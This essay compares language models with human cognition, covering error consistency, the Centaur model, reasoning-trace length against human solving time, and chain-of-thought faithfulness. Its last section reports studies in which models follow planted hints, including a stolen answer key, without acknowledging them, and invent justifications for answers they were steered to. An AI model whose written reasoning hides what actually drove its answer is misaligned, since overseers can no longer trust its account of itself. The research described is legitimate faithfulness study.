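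The size of an effect can be more informative than its direction. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of tests for comparing language models with people, found that digit-span difficulty ran in the same direction for both. But the models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists in the original order, compared with 33% for people, and only 61% of three-digit lists backwards, compared with 96% for people. The digits were still in the models' input when they answered, so these figures don't measure how much the models can remember. People seem to have trouble holding a long list in mind, while the models have trouble reversing even a short one.

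### Comparing errors problem by problem

Two solvers can have the same average score and fail on different problems. Error consistency measures whether they tend to fail on the same ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it to compare people with image-recognition networks and found that the two agreed little more than chance would predict. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

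κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both solvers are right or both are wrong. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and a pupil solves 70:

| | Pupil right | Pupil wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 15 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 15 |

The model and the pupil agree on 80 of the 100 problems, so observed agreement is 0.80. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so expected agreement would be 0.62. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa cannot exceed 0.74 here, because the model solves 80 problems and the pupil solves 70, so the model must be right on at least ten that the pupil gets wrong.

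A model and a pupil can have a moderately high kappa just because they find the same problems hard. Suppose 50 of 100 problems are so easy that both always get them right. On the other 50, the model is right 60% of the time and the pupil 40%, and their errors are independent. Their overall accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, and they agree on about 74 problems, so kappa is 0.32. Researchers can partly control for difficulty by comparing errors among equally difficult problems, and by checking how well a simple measure such as problem length predicts the pupil's errors.

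Like Opedal and colleagues' measure, kappa doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a pupil's wrong answer of 8 and a model's wrong answer of 11 count as agreement. Kappa is also of no use for a model that makes no errors, because its value with any pupil who makes mistakes is 0, whatever the two have in common.

### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Training on human responses can produce close agreement by any of these measures. The best-known example is Centaur, which scored poorly for structure on the Minimal Cognitive Grid. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original ones,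 and trained these to give high probability to what each participant chose. They did not train the model to predict the rest of the text, which provided context.

The *Nature* paper presents Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". For participants whose data were not used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, it gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that were not in its training data.

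Centaur predicted people's performance on a digit-span task better than the existing model, but when the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues (2025) tested it on longer lists than ordinary experiments use, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. People usually manage about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond on a reaction-time task when instructed to. Both experiments are easy to express in natural language, so the claim that Centaur can simulate human behavior in "any experiment" expressible that way is false as it stands. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behavior successfully would not explain it anyway.

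*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes a related objection, which it calls the ascription fallacy. The fallacy is to treat human-level performance as a sign of human-like computation, and then use a theory of how people do the task to explain the machine's output. The paper's main example is the two-step task. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien who may have treasure. Suppose the ship flies to the other planet instead, and the player finds treasure there. A player who plans ahead will switch ships next time, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will stay with the same ship. People mix the two strategies to varying degrees.

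Binz and colleagues found the same range of strategies when Centaur played by itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* replies that Centaur produces each choice in a single pass through the network, without explicitly combining the chance of reaching each planet with the value of what is there. This argument relies on the network's general design and doesn't establish what the network computes during that pass, so it doesn't rule out planning. It does show that the evidence doesn't justify calling Centaur a planner.

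The close fit the same critics got from ordinary language models with retrieval is weaker evidence than it looks. When they removed the information about the current round's reward, the fit of two of those models fell almost to chance. The critics also had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's directly.

Other critics asked whether Centaur uses the task instructions at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychological models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions for four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer J, and Centaur still did better than the psychological models on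 all four. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues.

Those two changes left a full record of what participants saw, chose and won, from which a human reader could also work out much of the task. Liu and Ding's most informative test removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the psychological models on two of the four tasks, so it must have been using regularities such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Predicting these habits, which are a real part of human behaviour, doesn't require understanding gardens or slot machines. But Centaur predicted best with the original text intact, so it wasn't relying on these habits alone.

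Binz and colleagues defend Centaur in the paper by saying that they tested more than its predictions of the next choice in a real person's record. They also had it generate whole runs of choices from its own earlier ones, which they consider a much stronger test. In one gambling task, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. In another experiment, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with matched statistics with only 35%, so it had learnt something more specific than how often each response occurs. Musslick (2025) accepts that Centaur is a significant step in predicting behaviour but judges that it is not yet a reliable simulator of participants. He adds that a simulator need not reproduce the mechanism. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold.

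*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for Centaur in a field far from its training data. It used Centaur to predict how people had answered questions about computer code in nine published studies. Centaur's predictions were closer to the human responses than the original Llama's. They also depended less on participants' earlier answers and more on information about the task, whereas a model that had learnt only response habits should do the opposite.

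The most convincing use of Centaur doesn't require it to resemble a mind. Binz and colleagues had a simple theory of how people choose between two products rated by experts, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the theory did not. They used these choices to find where the theory was too rigid. The revised theory predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can read and test it. Centaur's accuracy gave them an estimate of how predictable people's choices are, while the theory provided the explanation.

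### Competence without resemblance

Centaur can remember 256 digits, which makes it a poor model of human memory but doesn't mean it lacks the ability to remember. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) warn against treating a model's differences from people as proof that it lacks an ability, and they describe two ways of making this mistake.

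One mistake in interpreting errors is to overlook something else that got in the way of a correct answer, which is called auxiliary oversight. For example, Hagendorff and colleagues asked GPT-3-davinci-003 questions that contained a false assumption, such as one that put the Sagrada Família in the wrong city. The model accepted the assumption in 72% of them, counting only cases where it could give the relevant fact when asked directly. When they told it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, the share of correct answers rose from 18% to 54%, so the model could evidently do more than its first answers suggested.

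Extra help can also make a model seem to understand more than it does. After seven solved examples, the same model's accuracy on problems like the one about bats rose from 12% to 92%. But the answer to every problem of that type is the total time minus one unit, so the model may have learnt to subtract one without understanding doubling.

Comparing models with an idealised person also leads people to mistake errors for an inability to reason. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract card puzzles they were given. If failing those puzzles meant that a model could not reason logically, the same would be true of the mathematicians who failed them.

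The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a method as not genuine because people don't use it. A program that subtracts by counting up from the smaller number is really subtracting, although it never borrows. Its method matters to a psychologist who wants to explain why pupils find borrowing hard, but not to someone who only needs the right answer.

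## Solution length and human thinking time

A model that solves every problem makes no errors to compare with people's, but its solutions are still longer for some problems than for others. If solution length corresponds to human thinking time, researchers can use it to compare the model with people. Psychologists can use solving times similarly when a pupil makes no mistakes, for example to tell whether the pupil subtracts in columns or by counting up.

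### Seven tasks and two correlations

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in PNAS. They compared how long people took to answer problems with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. The problems came from seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, two kinds of formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

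In one comparison, between problems of the same type, Hu and Wang report a correlation of 0.57 between trace length and response time, averaged over the tasks. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

De Varda and colleagues also compared tasks. They averaged the times and trace lengths within each of the seven tasks, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.97. MIT News reported that arithmetic was the least demanding task and ARC the most demanding for both people and models.

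The 0.97 is weaker evidence than the 0.57, because averaging removes all the differences between problems of one type. Suppose a model wrote about 100 tokens for any sum, 500 for any logic problem and 5,000 for any grid puzzle, with some random variation. Its trace lengths would be unrelated to which sums people find hard, so its correlations within tasks would be about 0, but its correlation across tasks could still be close to 1. Any measure that puts the tasks in roughly the right order can produce a high correlation across tasks, including the amount of material in a problem. A grid puzzle has far more to take in than 7 + 5, and its answer takes much longer to give.

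A correlation based on seven points is also imprecise. Hu and Wang left out ARC, which they regard as a mainly visual task, and tested two OpenAI models on the other six tasks. The correlation across those tasks was 0.89. With six points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.3 to 0.99.

The amount of material can inflate the correlation within a task too. People need time to read a longer problem, and a model may write more because it restates the problem. A partial correlation adjusts for this. If x is trace length, y is response time and z is problem length, then

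partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

If trace length and time correlate at 0.57, and each correlates with problem length at 0.67, the partial correlation is only about 0.22.

Arthur (2026) made this adjustment on a new task in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. People and models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and by the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Problem length correlated with people's times at 0.67, but trace length in seven reasoning models still correlated with those times at 0.23 to 0.55 after the adjustment. Arthur chose this task because the form of the question doesn't show how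 hard it is, whereas with syllogisms a model could learn that certain forms usually get long answers.

The match doesn't seem to depend much on reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20 on Arthur's task, and R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher. The correlations depend on how carefully researchers measure trace length. Each human time was an average over about 30 people, while each model had written one trace per problem. When Arthur sampled 25 traces per problem from GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness and averaged their lengths, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

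### Three objections and the replies

In early 2026, PNAS published three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. In a letter summarised by Hu and Wang, Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour doesn't show similar mechanisms, much as Guest and Martin did with two clocks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is still an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. They placed the match at the rational level rather than the algorithmic one. A rational account explains behaviour as a sensible use of limited resources on a given problem, whatever steps the solver takes.

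This reply concedes most of the objection. If the claim is only that people think longer and models write longer solutions when a problem requires more work, then "these problems are hard for any solver" is no longer a rival explanation, because it is nearly the same claim.

In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 American adults and three reasoning models which of two invented social media posts, with randomly varied features, was more likely to break a content policy. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, and each model's token count rose by more than one standard deviation. The most obvious cue no longer separated the posts, so any sensible solver would have had to consider the other features. Across all pairs, the link was weaker, and an extra standard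 deviation of tokens went with just over one extra second of human decision time, which averaged 15 seconds.

The second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), reported new tests of the larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers changed the model's effort setting, which is meant to control how much it writes, and in one condition removed the trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues argued that if trace length reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have improved the answers and two-digit sums should have needed many more tokens. They suspect that the model reproduces a pattern in its training data, where harder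 problems come with longer worked solutions.

The accuracy result is less decisive than it looks because reasoning models already solve nearly all of the arithmetic problems, so longer traces can't improve their scores. People don't do better on 7 + 5 with an extra minute either. The condition without a trace is harder to dismiss. If the model can answer most of these problems without writing anything first, it doesn't need to write out its usual trace to solve them, and the trace's length could be a habit. Pylyshyn raised the same concern about programs that produce a response time as just another output.

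Critics pointed to long-winded traces for sums like 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect the main things that make a problem complex. Hu and Wang, citing the reply, attribute the long-winded traces to a minimum length, with traces for trivial problems being about as short as traces get.

The third letter, by Y. Hu, questioned whether the written tokens represent the model's computation at all. They may be scaffolding, text that shapes what the model writes next without describing how it gets to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful to predict human thinking time. This is reasonable, since a pupil's rough working can make no sense to anyone else and still fill more paper when the sum is harder. But the reply holds only if the amount of writing depends on the amount of computation, and Goodfire's *Reasoning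 Theater* describes models that keep writing after they have settled on an answer, to a degree that varies with the difficulty of the task.

### Effort settings, digits and carrying

In May 2026, Hu and Wang followed up the dispute by running GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. The average match with human times was almost identical at all three settings. They conclude that models learn during training how to distribute tokens over problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total.

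The unchanged match is weak support for this because the effort setting changed trace length so little. In arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged match is uninformative where the setting fails to change length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. Even a setting that did change length might have left the match unchanged, because Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of length and time. Doubling the length of every trace, for example, adds the same constant to each logarithm, which doesn't affect the correlation.

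Their comparisons within arithmetic are more useful. They tested whether models write more for subtraction than addition, for sums with a carry than without, for three numbers than two, and for two-digit numbers than one-digit ones. Across two formats (digits and words), two models and three settings, this gives 48 comparisons. The models wrote longer traces for the harder version in 47. In the exception, the smaller model at high effort wrote very slightly more for one-digit numbers than for two-digit ones when the problems were in words.

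Vankov and colleagues found similar lengths for one- and two-digit sums, which seems to contradict this result, but both can be true. They looked at only 12 problems and asked whether the model's extra length resembled people's extra thinking time. Hu and Wang drew on 168 problems and mainly counted how often length and human thinking time changed in the same direction. If a model wrote 50 tokens for one-digit sums and 52 for two-digit sums, Hu and Wang would count that as a match, while Vankov and colleagues could fairly say that the lengths barely differed. Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence requires solution length to rise as steeply as human thinking time, so matching the direction is only part of passing it.

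The 47 successes also amount to only about eight separate comparisons, because the three settings hardly changed the arithmetic traces and the two models are closely related and were given the same problems. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go in the human direction once in 256 tries. The results are therefore still good evidence that trace length rises with the difficulty of a sum.

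Carrying is the most interesting of the four comparisons because a carry adds no words or digits to the question. People took significantly longer over sums with a carry when the problems were written in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, with significantly longer traces for carries in digits at every effort setting. The smaller model did not, and with both models combined the effect in digits fell just short of significance. The agreement on problems in words is weak evidence of similarity, since a small sample could easily hide an effect in both people and models.

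This doesn't conflict with the missing carry effect in Opedal and colleagues' tests, which measured only accuracy. We would expect longer traces from a model that carries as a pupil does. But textbook solutions also use extra words for the carry, so a model that imitates their layout would write longer traces for these sums regardless of how it computes the digits.

### Models that copy another model's traces

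If the match comes from worked solutions in the training data, training a model on solutions that are longer for harder problems should produce it. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models that had learnt to reason by copying R1's traces, a process called distillation. They compared them with R1, with ordinary versions of the same six models, and with DeepSeek-V3. The results are averages over six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks.

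| Models | Correlation with human times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students that copied R1's traces | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Ordinary versions of the same six | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |

The students solved more problems than the ordinary versions, but their trace lengths matched human times much less well. This counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation, since R1 tends to write more where people take longer, and copying its traces did not teach the students to do the same. The test is confounded, though, because most of the students are far smaller than R1 and they may have learnt from traces about quite different problems.

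Hu and colleagues conclude that a human-like distribution of effort comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation destroys it. Their figures fit the claim about imitation better than the claim about reinforcement learning. The ordinary versions reached 0.53 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56 without R1's reasoning training, so most of the match can't depend on that training.

They also describe the students as inflating the ordinary versions' output by the same factor, about 2.44, on every problem. That can't explain the fall from 0.53 to 0.34, because multiplying every length by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor comes from comparing average tokens divided by accuracy, so it doesn't measure how length changed on individual problems. The students must also have distributed their tokens differently. Within tasks, their trace lengths had an average correlation of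 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary versions, so their pattern was, if anything, less like R1's.

### Unfamiliar problems

It is usually hard to say how much work a problem requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, got round this by training a small model from scratch on the written traces of a search algorithm, A*, which finds a route through a maze. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and picks the square n with the lowest value of

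f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves still to go. The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of how much work a maze takes, at least for that algorithm, and the length of its trace is proportional to it.

The model learnt from 500,000 mazes generated by a single method. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a correct route 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as A*'s. On mazes from a less similar generator, the two lengths were no longer related. The model did worst on grids with no walls, where a person would see a route at once. It found a valid route in only 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

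Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it requires. Their experiment shows that this can happen in a small model that learnt purely by imitation. Larger models have learnt from far more varied problems, and their traces often get longer as problems get harder. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose problems require combining several mental abilities, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty score, and essentially every model wrote more for harder problems.

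Trace length may follow some kinds of difficulty but not others. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, gave models problems that required keeping track of a changing state. The trace length at which a correct answer was most likely rose with the number of changes but not with the number of possible states. In a game where a ball is hidden under one of several cups and the cups are moved around, that length would depend on the number of moves, not the number of cups. Problems with more steps plausibly need longer traces because a trace is itself a series of steps. This may also explain why trace length and human thinking time often correlate, since people have to work through many such problems one step at a time too.

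Large models still show some odd lapses. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case in which R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add first and then square, though the second task includes the first. Made-up words are also difficult. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which Italian speakers judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. One paired a real target, such as *alcolismo*, with invented options, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, and the other paired an invented target with real options. The number of tokens R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used was not consistently related to how hard people found the items. When the options were invented, the models' choices agreed with people's no more than chance could explain, so the models and people may not have been doing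 the same task in any useful sense.

People also slow down on unfamiliar problems, so a model that is sensitive to familiarity resembles them in this respect. But a researcher who finds a good match on one set of problems can't assume it will hold on another.

### Long failures and short ones

Comparing problems with one another doesn't show what a solver does when it gets stuck. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, the analysis fits

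log(duration) = constant for the problem + β × correct

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant absorbs the difficulty of the problem. If β is positive, successful attempts last longer than failed attempts at the same problem. Converted into percentages, the separate estimates for people and reasoning models are:

| Task | People: successful attempts | Models: successful traces |
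|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the first two tasks, people spend longer when they succeed, while models write more when they fail. The evidence is strongest for ARC. The human difference in intuitive reasoning could be due to chance (p = 0.087). In relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors, and the models' figure changes sign when Wang analyses people and models together on the problems they have in common.

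Records of what people did on ARC help explain the difference. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people evidently gave up early, and others worked for a long time without success. Wang suggests that a solver continues as long as the expected benefit of another step outweighs the resources it uses. For a person, those resources are time and effort. The training that DeepSeek-AI described for R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and did not penalize length, so it may do little to make a model stop.

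Each model attempted each problem only once in these data, so the figures for models compare different models on the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares repeated attempts by the same model, using two models that both tried 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones for one model and 5,910 longer for the other. Both models had learnt from R1's traces, so they may not be typical of models trained by reinforcement learning. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on questions about what other people believe, also found that errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex questions.

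The relation between R1's trace length and its accuracy varies by problem. Marjanović and colleagues found several competition problems on which accuracy first rose with trace length and then fell. When R1 multiplied numbers of up to six digits, it was always right at any trace length, and with numbers of more than twelve digits it almost always failed. A long trace can therefore mean that a problem needs many steps, or that the attempt has gone wrong and the model hasn't stopped. Long human thinking times are ambiguous too, but on ARC, people's longer attempts at a given puzzle are more likely to succeed.

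### What a match in length can support

A test designer could reasonably use a model's token counts to predict which questions will take pupils longest, provided she first checks that the counts match real pupils' times on similar questions, even if she doesn't know why they match.

De Varda and colleagues' claim about the rational use of limited resources goes further, and the evidence supports part of it. Models produce longer traces on many problems that take people longer, even after researchers adjust for question length. But rational use of limited resources includes knowing when to give up, and people and models seem to differ in this on ARC.

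Trace length supports a claim that models and people share steps only if it varies in a way that a human procedure predicts and rival explanations do not. Many of the problems that people find hard would also be expected to produce longer traces because of the length of the question, the number of digits or the layout of textbook solutions. If sums are matched for question length and number of digits, those two factors can't explain longer traces on sums that require carrying, but textbook layout still can.

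## Whether the written steps produce the answer

If a model writes more for a sum with a carry only because textbooks do, the extra words may not help produce the answer. Premise 3 requires the words to be part of the computation that produces the answer, or at least to report that computation. Anyone who reads a trace as a record of thinking also assumes that its words mean the same to the model as to a reader. Arguments about traces often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

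### Causing, reporting and meaning

In Wei and colleagues' example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Suppose a model writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" and answers 9. If the steps *cause* the answer, changing the intermediate result from 3 to 4 would change the answer to 10. If the steps *report* what caused the answer, the network itself subtracted 20 and then added 6. If the steps *mean* to the model what they mean to us, the model must, among other things, treat the written 3 as the number three.

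Any of these can be true without the other two. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe a code in which a program writes every intermediate number ten too high and subtracts ten whenever it uses one. A model using this code would write 13 for the 3 apples left over and still answer 9. The 13 causes the answer, but a reader who took it literally would misunderstand the calculation.

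A program that always prints "I subtracted the apples used and added the apples bought" could be reporting its method correctly, even though it never uses the sentence to find the answer and the words mean nothing to it. Now suppose the question includes a note saying that the answer is 9, and the model writes the usual working but then copies the 9 from the note. The model may well treat the 3 in its working as three, and could double it if asked, but the working didn't cause the answer and doesn't show where it came from.

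Levy and colleagues compare a model to someone who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Only the text carries information from one token to the next, though the network can recompute the same internal results from that text. Each pass through the network allows a limited number of operations in sequence, so a long calculation may have to use the whiteboard. This is a good reason to expect written steps to matter on hard problems, but they may still be incomplete, since the person at the whiteboard may do several calculations in their head before writing a word.

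Researchers usually call a trace faithful if it correctly reflects what determined the answer. An unfaithful trace can still be useful for some purposes, as de Varda and colleagues argued when they used trace length to predict thinking time.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace reports the causes of an answer by planting a cause and checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option; in another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation; in another, the option came from unauthorized access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, a second language model judged whether the first had acknowledged in its trace that it relied on the hint.

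Models gave an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 such switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also tried a method that counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models, and the rate for the professor hint rose to 97.3%. The two methods may well score a trace differently if it contains a mention of the professor, a promise to check independently and then an argument for the professor's option.

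The final answers that users see are even less informative than the traces. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace may leave out the hint because any short account of a large computation must be incomplete. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for two others. Sampling more traces hardly raised it for less conspicuous hints.

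I don't think the 0.9 helps much. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Repeated sampling shows that the model can mention the hint, but that is of little use to someone relying on a trace that leaves it out.

Their more useful result comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that bypasses it. Hints that the trace never mentioned still influenced the answer partly through the trace. For example, a hint might lead the model to write down only the facts that favour one option. Those facts would help produce the answer, but the trace would omit the reason the model chose them.

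Failing the hint test doesn't make a model unlike people, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out what had influenced them. The test also covers only causes that a researcher has planted, so it wouldn't detect cases where a model writes out steps for carrying digits but its network added the numbers in some other way.

### Removing and replacing steps

Testing whether the written steps cause the answer requires changing the steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took questions that five small models had answered correctly and replaced the steps with three dots. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were anachronisms, logic, social rules and sports. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time, so most of these answers evidently didn't depend on the steps.

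When they instead edited the trace to imply the opposite answer, the models followed it much more often. On the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half its answers, although written steps did little to improve accuracy on that task overall. A model can therefore follow a trace it didn't need, so an experimenter who only corrupts traces will overestimate how much the model's own answers depended on them.

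The result is different on harder questions. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five reasoning models at every tenth of their length and had the model answer immediately from each partial trace. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 31% to 42% with no trace and 49% to 73% with the full one.

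They also replaced the trace with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no trace, across all models and both exams.

| Text before the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

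The trace has to concern the question to improve the score, and most of the gain disappears when its words are out of order. So the gain can't be explained by extra text or the appearance of reasoning alone. The no-trace scores may be somewhat too low, because a model that has learnt to reason at length may do badly when it must answer at once.

A full trace usually states the answer near the end, so a model could copy it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested this by deleting every sentence that declared an answer and then giving the trace to a model. Accuracy barely changed, but it fell gradually as the researchers cut more from the end of the trace, which suggests that useful information is spread through it.

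Much of a trace may still be unnecessary. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in openly available reasoning models had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. In arithmetic, the answers seem to depend mostly on the numbers in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from traces, with little effect on performance.

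Ballon and colleagues also took one model's partial traces that had led to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model could continue writing, it reached the right answer 43% to 68% of the time after receiving the first 20% of the trace, and 26% to 50% of the time after receiving 80%. Part of this drop may be because questions that a model still gets wrong so late in its trace tend to be harder. But the second model also repeated the first one's wrong answer more often after a longer trace, so the mistake seems to have carried over from the text.

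### Reading the answer before the trace states it

Cutting a trace shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Researchers can also look inside the network by training a probe on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Cox and colleagues took the activations at the last token before the trace began and calculated a direction:

w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

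They scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed along w. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On anachronisms, social rules and sports, the AUC was above 0.9 in all but one case. On logic, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

To test whether the vector w affects the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector perpendicular to w. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi reversed its answer and supported the new answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

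These results show that a small model can write a justification to fit an answer, at least when researchers push it towards that answer. They are weaker evidence that it normally does so. Cox and colleagues also added w while the model was writing the final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the trace. On the one reasoning model they tried, they could sometimes read the answer in advance but had little success changing it.

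The written steps can be useful even when a probe can read the answer at the start. On the sports questions, where the probes mostly did very well, written steps still raised accuracy by an average of about 9 points. The answer the network initially favors may still change on some questions.

In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Goodfire researchers followed such changes through whole traces. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of a trace: training a probe on the activations so far, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model whether the text already indicated a final answer.

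On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the beginning, long before the text indicated a choice. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

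On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did, with 0 meaning the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the two sets of questions.

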